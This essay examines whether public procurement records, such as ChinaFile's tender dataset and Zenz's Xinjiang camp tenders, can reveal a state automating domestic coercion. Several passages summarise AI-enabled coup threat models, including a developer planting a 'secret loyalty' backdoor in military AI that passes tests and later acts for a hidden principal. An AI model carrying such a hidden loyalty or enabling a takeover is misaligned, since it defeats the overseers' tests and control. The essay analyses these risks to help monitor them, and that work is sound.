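# Public procurement records as evidence that a state is automating domestic coercion

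## Why purchases might show who a state relies on to use force

Public procurement records are the documents that governments and their suppliers produce when a state buys goods or services. The most familiar are the tender, a public call for companies to bid, and the award notice, which names the company that won the contract and often the price. Budgets, export records and company filings also record some of this spending. Police forces, border guards and armies buy much of their equipment this way, so researchers have used these records to study domestic coercion, meaning a state's use or threat of force against people inside its borders, by police, paramilitaries, border guards or soldiers. China, particularly the region of Xinjiang, is the best-studied case.

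Most security purchases are routine, such as replacements for worn-out police vehicles and radios. Drones, patrol robots, camera networks and analysis software are harder to interpret because they can take over work from officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to do it. A government that buys them may need fewer people's cooperation the next time it wants to use force at home, or it may just have a better-equipped police force that works much as it did before. The central question is whether purchase records can distinguish between these two cases. The answer matters only if refusal has actually limited what rulers can do.

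### Security forces that refused

As recently as 2025, Madagascar's government was limited by its dependence on soldiers who were willing to use force. Protests over police brutality and shortages of water and power began there on 25 September. On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT joined the crowds in the capital, and its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, declared in a video that his soldiers would "refuse orders to shoot", according to AFP's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* (2025). The soldiers also called on other security forces to refuse, the German broadcaster DW reported. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country that weekend. On 14 October Randrianirina announced on national radio that the military had taken power. He added that it was dissolving every institution except the lower house of parliament, according to Reuters' *Madagascar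 army colonel says military has taken charge of nation* (2025). CAPSAT had also played a major role in the 2009 coup that first brought Rajoelina to power, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK's *Madagascar president says attempted coup under way* (2025).

In China in 1989, by contrast, the army crushed the demonstration in Tiananmen Square even though Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to help. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the country's most prestigious formations. A military court tried him for disobeying a martial law order; Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. A six-hour video of the trial later leaked, and Human Rights in China published a full transcript in *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). Xu told the court that he had acted on conscience and professional judgement,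 according to Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths*.

Xu was one officer whom his commanders could replace, whereas CAPSAT was an armed unit that acted in public and called on other units to follow. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, gives a reason this difference should matter in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he says soldiers in a crisis want to end up on the winning side, so each one's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. On this account, a refusal changes little unless it is public, because only then can it change what every other soldier expects.

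Elected governments face the same limit. Some South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, their refusals probably prevented something worse.

### The risk of arming a force that can repress

Political scientists treat the ruler's position as a problem of delegation. Svolik (2012) writes in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and specialized internal security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships, but lack the personnel, equipment and training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. Soldiers are the last resort, and a dictator who keeps them out of repression is vulnerable to such an uprising. But whatever enables soldiers to defeat the opposition also enables them to turn on the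 regime. Svolik calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for the trouble that arises when one party must rely on another whose interests differ from its own.

A ruler's relationship with the army takes one of three forms, depending on how much the ruler needs it. Where the ruler needs it little, or accepts some risk of mass unrest to keep control of it, the army stays weak and obedient. Where mass opposition is unusually strong, the ruler concedes whatever the officers demand. Cuba in 1936 came close to this. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticized the military budget and vetoed a bill that widened the army's role in rural education, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress did. Between these extremes, the two sides bargain, each testing how far the other will go, and sometimes one of them misjudges. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013)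 presents a game-theoretic model of this relationship. The model implies that military intervention in politics is most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat, and Svolik's cross-country data on interventions support the prediction.

Rulers have long paid their forces to stay loyal. Svolik compares the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian militaries ran with the gifts of money that Roman emperors gave their guards. Some rulers have also recruited by kinship or sect. Saddam Hussein staffed Iraq's internal security services overwhelmingly with men from Tikrit, his place of origin, and the Assads favored members of their own minority sect, the Alawis, for key security posts in Syria. These measures change who might refuse orders and how much they would lose by refusing, but the ruler still depends on people to use force.

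Relying on security agents can hurt a ruler even when nobody mutinies. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) modeled the agencies that stop opponents from organizing. In their model, agents can use political influence to gain at the ruler's expense, or enrich themselves through corruption that takes nothing directly from the ruler. The ruler is more likely to survive when agents have only the political option, because the option of corruption distorts their incentives to do the job. A ruler might therefore want to replace security staff with machines for reasons largely unrelated to fear of a coup.

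### The claim that AI could end the dependence

Several works published in 2025 argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a ruler escape this problem altogether. The fullest statement is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and produce, which spreads power through a society. It argues that AI able to do all of that work would make it technically feasible to replace those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. The reluctance of soldiers and officials to follow illegal orders, which the paper considers a crucial historical check on power, would then no longer constrain the ruler.

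They expect pressure to make military AI follow the law, and don't assume that the machines would be servile by default. But they worry that a head of state could insist on obedience as commander-in-chief, that it may be hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, and that a war scare could rush deployment. A ruler also wouldn't have to automate a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out of the way. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says a tenth of the machines could be enough if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

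The argument depends on AI far more advanced than the systems that existed when it was written in April 2025. This AI would be able to outperform top human experts and control robots that fully replace soldiers. Remotely piloted drones and cameras that recognize faces fall far short of that.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming a plot. They note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus, and that those people restrain the government in two ways. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it antagonizes them too much or harms the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organization. Automation weakens both restraints, even though a state may automate simply for administrative efficiency or to compete with its neighbors.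 Control is another reason to automate. An AI system that its owners fully controlled would not build its own power base like the armed rival in Svolik's theory, take bribes like the corrupt agent in Dragu and Przeworski's model, or object on grounds of conscience like General Xu.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator's supporters can abandon him later even if they are loyal now. A regime with an automated army and police could avoid this risk by storing a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and continually replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

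These arguments all concern what future systems would make possible, and the historical evidence behind them comes from forces made up of people. The arguments establish a motive and a mechanism, but whether any government is moving toward such systems is a separate, empirical question.

### Whether the dependence only moves

The main objection is that machines still need people to operate or supervise them, repair them, write and update their software, and supply their parts. If so, automation shifts the ruler's dependence from soldiers to these workers and suppliers, any of whom can refuse or bargain.

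Forethought's list of policy ideas describes staff at AI companies as having a lot of bargaining power over their employers, and proposes that they organize to limit how governments use their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a government cannot rewrite an AI system's terms of service on its own. The report also describes a danger that closely resembles Svolik's dilemma, with a programmer in the general's place. Someone at the developer could build a "secret loyalty" into a military system, so that it passes the army's tests and later acts for a hidden principal. A ruler who bought an automated guard to avoid relying on his officers could therefore give his supplier the means to use force against him.

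Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Davidson whether arms manufacturers had ever used their own weapons to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case and gave two explanations. First, weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the military trains those soldiers, who he said are strongly committed to the rule of law. Second, a military buys from several companies, which would all have to collude. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and the market for the most advanced AI might shrink to one, two or three companies.

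He was explaining how a company might seize power, but the same two changes also affect what a ruler needs. A few companies and their technical staff are easier to watch, pay or threaten than an army of conscripts. They also consent at a different moment. The soldiers of CAPSAT faced a crowd and an order to shoot at it, whereas a technician who services a drone months before it is used has no such order to consider and may never learn what the drone did.

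Still, ten engineers could hold more leverage over a state than a thousand riot police if only those engineers understand its targeting software. The state can replace a conscript in a day, but it may have no replacement for them. So the reply does not defeat the objection for every system. Whether it does depends on how many people must keep cooperating for the system to work, how easily the state could replace them, and who gives them orders.

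### Loyalty-replacing automation and routine modernization

Those facts are the basis for a definition. Loyalty-replacing automation is automation that lets a ruler use force with fewer people who could refuse, and that puts control in fewer hands. It has three conditions, and a purchase has to meet all of them:

1. A machine does something that used to need a person's consent.
2. Fewer people can refuse as a result, counting operators, maintainers, programmers and suppliers along with police and soldiers.
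3. Control over the machine sits in fewer hands than control over the people it replaced.

Routine modernization is the purchase of newer equipment to cut costs or improve safety or effectiveness, without changing whose consent the state needs to use force. Examples include new body armor and a bomb-disposal robot that keeps an officer away from the bomb but still needs the same squad to operate it.

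Many purchases will fall between the two. A police force that buys drones, keeps all its officers and hires pilots does not meet the second condition, because it has added people who can refuse orders. A state that automates its army heavily could fail the third condition if it adopted either of two safeguards that Forethought suggests, because its ruler would still have to persuade people. One safeguard puts each small group of autonomous weapons under its own junior officer, so a general can command the whole force only through human subordinates. The other requires several people to approve any order to a large group of machines.

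The three conditions do not include motive. A finance ministry that buys machines only to save on wages could bring about loyalty-replacing automation without intending to, which is close to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. A ruler who badly wants a force that cannot disobey may still buy equipment that takes a hundred cooperative people to run. Leaving out motive makes the conditions easier to apply to documents, since a tender seldom includes the buyer's real reasons.

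### Why purchases are a candidate sign

Loyalty is hard to observe directly. Soldiers who doubt a regime have good reason to hide it, and Rajoelina evidently did not foresee what CAPSAT would do. Purchases of machines are easier to observe because public spending usually leaves records. A contract for drones has a buyer, a date and often a price, and its specification, which sets out what the product must do, may indicate how many people the equipment needs and who will control it. Payrolls and maintenance contracts can help show whether the number of people who could refuse orders has fallen.

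Researchers worried about AI-enabled coups have also looked to procurement records. Forethought's report on coups notes that secrecy is virtually impossible today because building a significant military force takes many people a long time. It also lists abusing procurement procedures as one way a head of state might assemble a personal guard. Forethought's later list of policy ideas proposes an automated tracker of relevant procurement decisions and systematic freedom-of-information requests for records of the AI that governments buy.

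The same two documents also note that military and intelligence work is often classified, and that advanced AI might eventually let someone design and manufacture weapons quickly with hardly any people. Purchase records are therefore better suited to detecting a slow replacement of staff through years of ordinary-looking contracts than a sudden, secret build-up.

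## How a purchase becomes a public record and then a dataset

In July 2019 a local government office in Xiqiao, a Chinese town of roughly 300,000 people, invited bids to supply 300 cameras compatible with facial recognition software, along with poles, lights and rented fiber-optic cable. Researchers for ChinaFile, the Asia Society's digital magazine, found the tender online. It is one of about 76,000 notices behind ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), a report by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg. The conclusions such a dataset can support depend on which stages of a purchase left a public record, and on what researchers lost or added when collecting the records.

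### From budget line to maintenance contract

A budget line shows that a government planned to spend money on something, but rarely what the money bought. Project Sharp Eyes is a national Chinese campaign to cover public spaces with cameras. A central government plan projected that 250 model cities would allocate 10 billion renminbi to it between 2016 and 2020, according to ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*. The award notices for the campaign in ChinaFile's data total more than 14 billion renminbi (about $2.1 billion) over roughly the same years. The plan covered only the model cities, so the difference doesn't mean the campaign overspent.

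Officials sometimes publish lists of what they might want before any tender exists. Such a list proves only that they are interested. *Xiamen Government AI Use Cases*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, presents one Chinese city's list of more than 100 ways it might use AI, with a contact for each. Most of the uses are innocuous, such as catching errors in paperwork, but several involve surveillance.

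A tender is better evidence of intent, because it shows that a particular office wanted a particular product and often how much it planned to pay. In Bouchard's *New York Times Reporters Discuss Covering China’s Expanding Surveillance State*, Times reporter Paul Mozur, who has worked with Chinese tenders, says officials are frank in them because they are telling contractors what they need. But according to ChinaFile, intermediary companies run the bidding for local agencies, posting the notices and writing the sometimes lengthy annexes. Two counties in Gansu province used identical language to describe a system that would calculate a daily risk score for everyone it caught on camera. Both counties may have wanted that exact system, or someone may have reused a template.

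The specification, usually an annex to the tender, can be the most useful record for working out who could still refuse an order, because it may show which tasks are automated and which are left to people. In 2016, officials in a district of Jinan wanted a system that would identify vehicles entering the area for the first time and automatically text a warning to police officers. An officer would presumably still decide whether to stop the car.

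Specifications also state the performance a buyer wants, which is easy to mistake for the performance the equipment achieves. According to ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, a buyer in Liaoning province wanted equipment that could recognize more than 100 car brands with 97 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night. Albert Fox Cahn, a surveillance expert whom ChinaFile interviewed, thinks companies competing for these contracts probably exaggerate what their products can do.

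An award notice shows that the agency committed to a purchase, but a missing notice proves little. The purchase may have fallen through, the agency may have neglected to post the result, or officials may have removed it. Some portals also publish later stages. Colombia's newer system includes the contract, changes to it and the payments, according to *Discretion at the Margin* (2026). A payment record proves that money changed hands, but not that the product works.

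Delivery and use are much harder to document. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) report in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* that police in Fuzhou wanted to install a camera in the lobby of a Days Inn. The hotel's front desk manager told the reporters that the camera had no facial recognition and did not feed video into the police network. The manager may have been mistaken, but the tender can't show whether the camera had these functions.

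The same problem is worse with software, since a buyer can pay for a capability that does not yet exist. In 2022 police in Tianjin bought software from the camera maker Hikvision that was meant to predict protests, according to Techdirt's *The Future Of Policing In China Is Pervasive, Surveillance-Driven Law Enforcement* (2022). It scored the likelihood that people who file complaints about local officials would travel to Beijing. Under the procurement document, machine-learning models would be trained on this data later. Another Chinese company struggled to develop its predictive surveillance technology while US restrictions were in place, according to Barnes's *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (2026).

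Buyers can also use equipment for more than they disclosed. Some recipients of US federal housing grants bought cameras and then used them to track tenants with facial recognition and to find lease violations that justified evictions, according to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025). The grant rules did not forbid these uses.

Maintenance contracts offer indirect evidence of use. An agency that pays for repairs year after year probably still has the equipment running, and the contract may identify outsiders whose cooperation the agency needs. But the contract is weak evidence of how well the equipment performs, and buyers may not know either. GAO, the US federal audit office, lists monitoring performance among the government's long-standing difficulties with purchases.

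Agencies obtain some AI without a tender, through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features built into existing software, according to The Living Library, a site that collects research on governance.

### How ChinaFile built its dataset

Chinese government procurement reached nearly 3.38 trillion yuan in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's government procurement tops 3.3 trln yuan in 2024* (2025), and construction and engineering made up the largest share. Anyone studying surveillance has to filter out nearly all of it. Batke and Ohlberg used the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a national website with notices dating back to 2001, and kept only notices that passed two tests.

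To enter the dataset, a procurement record had to contain a surveillance keyword and, in the field for the buyer's name, a purchaser keyword. Some surveillance keywords were products, such as "facial recognition camera", and others were campaigns, such as Project Sharp Eyes. The purchaser keywords restricted the dataset to public security bureaus, the Communist Party's political and legal commissions, offices that handle petitions, and the local state and Party offices that oversee them. This would exclude a museum buying cameras to protect its paintings, but it also excluded any agency that monitors people as a secondary task.

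The search produced 76,375 notices posted between 29 June 2004 and 19 May 2020. About 7,000 (9 percent) came with supplementary documents, some of them hundreds of pages long. Only several hundred notices explained at length why officials wanted the equipment, and ChinaFile took its case studies from these. The vivid passages about controlling people therefore come from a small and probably unrepresentative part of the data.

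A program assigned notices to places by comparing their titles and purchaser names with an official list of place names, down to the village level. A second program looked for the price but failed on some notices, which lowers the spending totals.

Double counting inflates the number of purchases. The website has a separate page for each phase of a purchase, so the same cameras can appear in an initial announcement, a modification and an award. To reduce the problem, ChinaFile made a smaller dataset from the 22,061 notices labeled as awards, which are 29 percent of all notices. Many of the other 71 percent are earlier pages for purchases that also have an award notice, so that figure is not the share of purchases that failed. Colombia's newer system has a similar problem, because a single multi-stage procedure appears as two or three records.

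Some keywords also produced false hits. The worst was *ping'an*, which means "peaceful" or "safe". It is part of the Chinese name of Safe Cities, a video surveillance campaign that began in 2003, but it also appears in many place names, so a notice from a township called Ping'an could match whatever the township was buying. ChinaFile kept the word in the main search because dropping it would have lost many relevant notices. For its studies of local budgets, where a few false hits could distort a total, it replaced *ping'an* with five longer phrases, such as those for "safe cities" and "safe campuses", and required a keyword in the notice's title. It then chose places with at least 50 notices and fairly complete prices, and read individual documents to find prices the program had missed.

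Batke and Ohlberg think their totals are most likely too low overall, because they could collect only the notices that agencies had posted and left online. The gaps are systematic, with just 176 notices from Xinjiang, where surveillance was expanding especially fast.

The same team used a different rule to study how officials monitor online opinion. According to ChinaFile's *Methodology*, a notice needed a keyword in its title or in the buyer's name, which yielded 3,108 notices, 1,271 of them awards. A title search produces fewer false hits but misses purchases with vague titles. Comparing the two datasets can't show how much bigger one kind of purchasing is than the other, because the two rules would return different numbers even from identical spending. The online-opinion study also used a police notice from the city of Tieling, which the team found on a provincial procurement website outside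 its main search.

### What the notices showed

The number of surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. Part of that rise could come from agencies posting more notices online. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment. The phrase "human face" appeared in one award notice in 2009, about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019.

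Most purchases were less advanced than those numbers suggest. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that attracts tourists. Motives also varied. Raoyang county in Hebei spent more than 191 million renminbi on surveillance, apparently to stop a gang that was stealing oil and gas. In some places, surveillance purchases in a single year equaled half of all public security spending, though a large multiyear contract can make one year look exceptional.

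The award notices named more than 8,500 different purchasing agencies. About 65 percent of purchasers had "public security" in their names, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, and roughly a tenth were Party organizations. Thousands of offices with separate camera systems are a poor fit for the third condition of loyalty-replacing automation, that fewer people should hold control. But many agencies were buying software to connect those systems. In 2019, Beijing wanted a platform that could take footage from some 200,000 cameras and expand to a million. Even a fully connected network would concentrate only the ability to watch. The police who act on what it finds would still be numerous, and ChinaFile's data don't show how many officers a camera system replaced or required.

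ChinaFile then gave the New York Times a larger set of more than 100,000 bidding documents, which the newspaper's reporters analyzed for over a year. Chinese law requires agencies to keep and publish bidding records, but Qian and colleagues found the documents scattered across web pages that were hard to search and often disappeared without notice. They reported that all 31 mainland Chinese provinces and regions used devices that collect information from nearby phones, and that at least 25 had built databases of men's DNA. Police in Fujian province estimated that they had 2.5 billion facial images in storage at any given time.

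A bidding document alone cannot show that police use a device. For some of their findings, the reporters had other evidence. They questioned hotels and suppliers, and obtained an internal product presentation from Megvii, a large surveillance contractor, for software that they found police were already using. Muyi Xiao, one of the reporters, also searched the Chinese internet for videos, and one story included footage of officials taking DNA samples. The bidding documents sometimes contradicted the image of an all-seeing state. In one, the Ministry of Public Security, China's top police agency, complained that the country's video systems still lacked analytical capabilities and that their data remained scattered.

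### Searching by keyword or by supplier

ChinaFile started with search terms and identified the companies afterwards. Researchers can also start with a list of companies and look for their sales to the police, as economists have done with contracts won by Chinese facial recognition firms. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* (2022) used procurement records and trade exhibition documents to examine how Chinese police acquire technology from US companies.

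A supplier search can find a contract with a vague title, such as "equipment upgrade", if a known surveillance firm won it. But if the firm also sells parking systems, the search will return contracts for those too. It also misses contracts when the manufacturer isn't the seller. Chinese agencies usually award surveillance contracts to third parties, which buy the equipment and pass it on, so manufacturers' names rarely appear in the initial notices, though some are listed in the annexes.

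Company ownership also makes it difficult to identify the largest suppliers. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related purchases by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent companies. Without that step, a large group that bids through ten subsidiaries would look like ten small suppliers. But they relied on companies' own disclosures, and some companies disclosed much more than others.

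Keyword searches have a clear advantage over supplier searches for finding tools built on freely available AI models. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites a collection of Chinese military procurement records in which buyers explicitly ask for tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Any contractor can download the model and build such a tool, so a search for contracts won by DeepSeek's developer would miss most of these purchases. The paper also cautions that procurement records show which tools agencies say they are adopting, but are less informative about which ones they routinely use.

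### What Chinese, US and EU portals publish

Differences between countries' records partly reflect what their portals were designed to publish. The table compares three of them.

| Portal | What it publishes | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Government Procurement Network | Tenders, modifications and awards from central and local agencies, some with specifications | Notices that agencies never posted or later removed, and some that appear only on provincial sites |
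| USAspending | Federal contracts and grants after award, with recipient, amount and a short description | Purchases that state and local police make with their own money, and most specifications |
| Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) | Tenders and awards from EU countries, with standard product codes | Most contracts below the EU's value thresholds |

All three systems make exceptions for security. China's Government Procurement Law does not apply to purchases that involve national security or state secrets, and the armed forces have their own procurement rules. USAspending leaves out classified contracts. The EU's treaties allow a member state to withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A ruler's most sensitive purchases could be missing from any of these records, and a country may appear to have more police contracts than others only because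 it publishes more of them.

US tenders appear on a separate site, SAM.gov, so researchers have to combine the two. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) searched both for military AI contracts, using terms such as "AI agent" and "decision support". Many contracts omitted technical details because the work was classified or commercially sensitive, and the paper describes its results as conservative. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counted 472 contracts from 2022 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. This method would miss a contract for a drone that tracks people automatically if the description read only "unmanned aircraft".

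Official product and industry codes were not designed to replace keyword searches. CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* notes that important technologies often cut across US industry codes. EU codes instead describe products, in a hierarchy from broad categories to narrow ones. As the French data in *TenderKG* (2026) illustrate, a single tender may contain several lots, each with its own code, so a count of lots will exceed a count of tenders. Fields can also be empty or wrong. In *A Decade of Public Procurement in Spain* (2026), a dataset drawn from Spain's official gazette, some contracts have no price, supplier or code, and an extraction error put a tribunal that settles procurement disputes in the ranking of contractors.

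### Classifying tenders with language models

Language models can classify millions of notices by meaning, which helps with words like *ping'an*. The World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026) contains 17,865 contracts that models judged to involve AI, out of 6,127,564 from the World Bank, the EU's TED portal and the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that promotes open procurement data. The catalogue entry names GPT-5 as the classifier, but Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*, name DeepSeek and Gemini and warn that the classification may not be exactly reproducible.

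The World Bank's catalogue entry gives no error rate, and even a tiny one matters because only about 0.3 percent of the contracts ended up in the AI dataset. If the models had wrongly accepted one in every thousand of the others, about 6,100 contracts, a third of the dataset, would be false hits. Tenders for police robots are probably rarer still, so a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time could be wrong about most of the tenders it flags.

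McFaul and colleagues filtered the notices by keyword before a language model sorted them, which reduces this problem. They also annotated some contracts by hand and judged the model's work accurate. But their category was broad. It included virtual reality and logistics systems as well as autonomous vehicles, so the total of 2,857 is not a count of autonomous weapons.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for checking by hand. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined 52,500 judgments by seven models, with ten answers per item, on a public, human-labeled benchmark. A standard statistical method, which assumes that a model's repeated answers are independent, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. A model that misreads a text once tends to misread it again, so consistent answers can be mistaken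 for accurate ones.

Error rates on actual purchase records are available for the harder task of assigning each item one of thousands of product codes. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, tested older machine-learning methods and small language models on 1.26 million purchase lines from California and Washington state. On the California data, the strongest of the older methods was wrong 44 percent of the time when the same item description had appeared in its training data, and 68 percent of the time when the description was new. Some of the errors came from the human labels, because buyers had given different codes to identical descriptions so often that no program reading only the text could have exceeded 79.4 percent accuracy. Gupta works for a company that sells such software, but these results do little to promote it.

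Deciding whether a tender concerns surveillance should be easier than choosing among 13,399 codes. But Gupta's comparison of old and new text also applies to police tenders, because agencies reuse language, as the two Gansu counties did. If copies of one template are in both the training data and the test data, a classifier will look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all copies of a template in one set or the other. They also need to hand-check a sample of the notices the classifier rejected, because checking only the accepted ones would not reveal the relevant tenders it missed.

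## What tenders and police job notices showed in Xinjiang

ChinaFile's large dataset contains very few notices from Xinjiang. Most of what tenders revealed about the region comes from a far smaller collection that the researcher Adrian Zenz assembled and read by hand. In *Thoroughly Reforming Them Towards a Healthy Heart Attitude*, Zenz (2018) used 78 tenders to document the construction of internment camps. He and James Leibold, a specialist in Chinese politics, also counted police job notices. These show whether the same authorities were hiring people while they bought machines, though they are not procurement records.

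Most people in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, are Uyghurs or belong to other mostly Muslim peoples. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, overwhelmed the local police in July 2009, and Uyghur militants carried out attacks in Xinjiang and elsewhere in China in 2013 and 2014. Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Under him the authorities covered Xinjiang with small police stations and, from spring 2017, interned a large share of its Muslim adults in camps without trial. They said little about the camps in public, but local governments often advertised online for people to build and staff them.

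### Tenders for re-education camps

The tenders date from April 2016 to May 2018. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a list of them with their dates, descriptions and any available prices. Counties and cities issued most of them, nearly always in areas with large Muslim populations. A few came from units of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization that runs farms and towns. Zenz found many of the notices on private bidding websites, which ChinaFile's search of the national portal did not cover. He put the total value of all the tenders at about 755 million renminbi, though he had to estimate the camps' share of some larger contracts.

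Most of the money was for buildings. Payzawat county wanted a 35,000-square-meter facility for 103 million renminbi. On one day in June 2017, Maralbeshi county issued several tenders for "legal system training schools" that included prison buildings, quarters for armed police, four watchtowers, a hospital and a supermarket. Other buyers wanted curtains, food deliveries, or 900 smartphones so that people in the camps could talk to their relatives. The electronics were mainly video surveillance systems, with some access controls and communication equipment. Ruoqiang county sought 122 cameras that would leave "no dead angles" in one facility.

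None of these tenders called the buildings camps, so Zenz had to infer their purpose, starting with their names. Most of the names included the phrase "transformation through education", which officials had used since the early 2000s for efforts to make followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement give up their beliefs. They also used it for the compulsory treatment of drug addicts, but usually had a different term for re-educating convicted prisoners. In June 2017 a paper from the Communist Party's school in Urumqi recommended a transformation center in every county, with room for at least 300 people. It listed three types of facility, whose names also appeared in the tenders.

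The physical features supported this reading. Buyers asked for barbed wire, guard rooms and reinforced doors, and one wanted doors and beds for prison cells. Cell doors are much harder to explain as protection against attack than walls are. Militants had attacked police stations in the region, so a wall could plausibly have been meant to keep attackers out.

Facilities with "vocational training" in their names were harder to classify. According to the tender for Karamay's planned training center, it would put "key persons" through transformation. Elsewhere the evidence was indirect. Qitai county bought 260 special police uniforms for its training center's security staff. Maralbeshi advertised 320 training center jobs that required only a middle school education, but applicants had to be Han, China's majority ethnic group. By contrast, teachers at what seemed to be a genuine vocational school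 in Aksu prefecture needed a degree. Zenz thought some centers probably did focus on job skills, and that each had to be examined individually.

Satellite images showed whether planned facilities had been built, which tenders alone cannot show. At one site in Konashahar county, images show only fields in March 2017 but finished buildings, walls and watchtowers by December. Zenz measured about 26,200 square meters of floor space in the main buildings, compared with the 26,855 specified in the tender. At a larger site in Qaghiliq county, he estimated that the eight main buildings had about 69,000 of the planned 82,000 square meters. Smaller buildings made up some of the difference.

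### Counting police jobs

Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force, but its government has advertised jobs online since 2006. For *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*, Zenz and Leibold (2017) gathered notices from hundreds of regional websites and found 31,687 security jobs advertised in 2016, more than three times as many as in 2015. Their later count, in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo*, found 90,866 security jobs advertised between August 2016 and July 2017, nearly twelve times the number in 2009, the year of the riots.

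About 95 percent of these jobs were for auxiliary police, who work on contract without full police status and usually earn less than regular officers. Most would staff "convenience police stations", small posts that offer phone charging and first aid but exist mainly for surveillance. Central Urumqi and Kashgar had one every 300 to 500 meters. The researchers based their estimate of 7,500 stations on an article about a purchase of heating and cooling equipment for 7,300 of them. Several hundred more had apparently opened since.

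*China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (2018), Zenz's written testimony to a US House subcommittee, gives a revised total of 100,680 jobs for Chen's first year, 86 percent of them auxiliary. Both versions of the count imply about 86,000 auxiliary jobs, so the revision mostly added other positions.

Authorities also did not fill every job they advertised. In a sample of twelve auxiliary recruitment drives from 2017, they filled an average of 63 percent of the places. If that was typical, Xinjiang hired about 54,000 auxiliaries from the first year's notices, still a large number. Zenz and Leibold excluded readvertised vacancies and notices for fewer than 50 jobs.

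To estimate the size of the whole force, they assumed that 75 percent of police jobs advertised since 2008 had been filled and that 3 percent of officers left each year. This gave 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with an estimated 212 nationally. Carrdus (2023) points out in *Policing East Turkistan* that these figures leave out the Production and Construction Corps' own police and the People's Armed Police, a national paramilitary force whose strength in the region is unknown.

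### What one county wanted

Shawan is a mostly Han county of about 200,000 people in northern Xinjiang. In 2017 its public security bureau (the local police) issued a tender for surveillance equipment and attached a 200-page study, which ChinaFile later posted online as *Xinjiang Shawan County Smart (Safe) Project Feasibility Study*. Shawan then had 484 cameras feeding several separate systems. The plan was for a network of 4,791, according to ChinaFile. Only 70 would have facial recognition, and 50 of those were for mosques.

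The anthropologist Darren Byler examined the study and related contracts for ChinaFile's *Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions*. The system was supposed to take 0.8 seconds to compare a face with a watch list of 300,000 people, more than live in the county. Technicians would decide how closely a face had to match. The police would also receive video from hotels, shops and schools, which would have given them control over much more of the county's surveillance.

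In December 2017 the bureau announced that it would pay a company from Shenzhen 105 million renminbi to build the system, then 17.7 million a year for ten years to maintain it. Maintenance would cost 177 million, more than construction, and the police would rely on an outside supplier for a decade. The study proposed facial recognition software from Megvii, but this does not prove that Megvii sold any. The company denies doing business in Xinjiang apart from selling systems that register hotel guests with the police.

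Shawan was also hiring. The study called for 77 convenience police stations, and local media and job notices indicate that 42 went up in 2017. The bureau recruited at least 490 auxiliaries for them, advertised for another 300 in 2018 and recruited 200 more in 2019. That year the police also said they needed to debug the system so that checkpoints could recognize all legal residents automatically and staff would not have to check them by hand. This is the clearest sign in the Shawan records that officials wanted machines to take over work from people, and it came while the county was still adding staff.

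### Why more machines came with more staff

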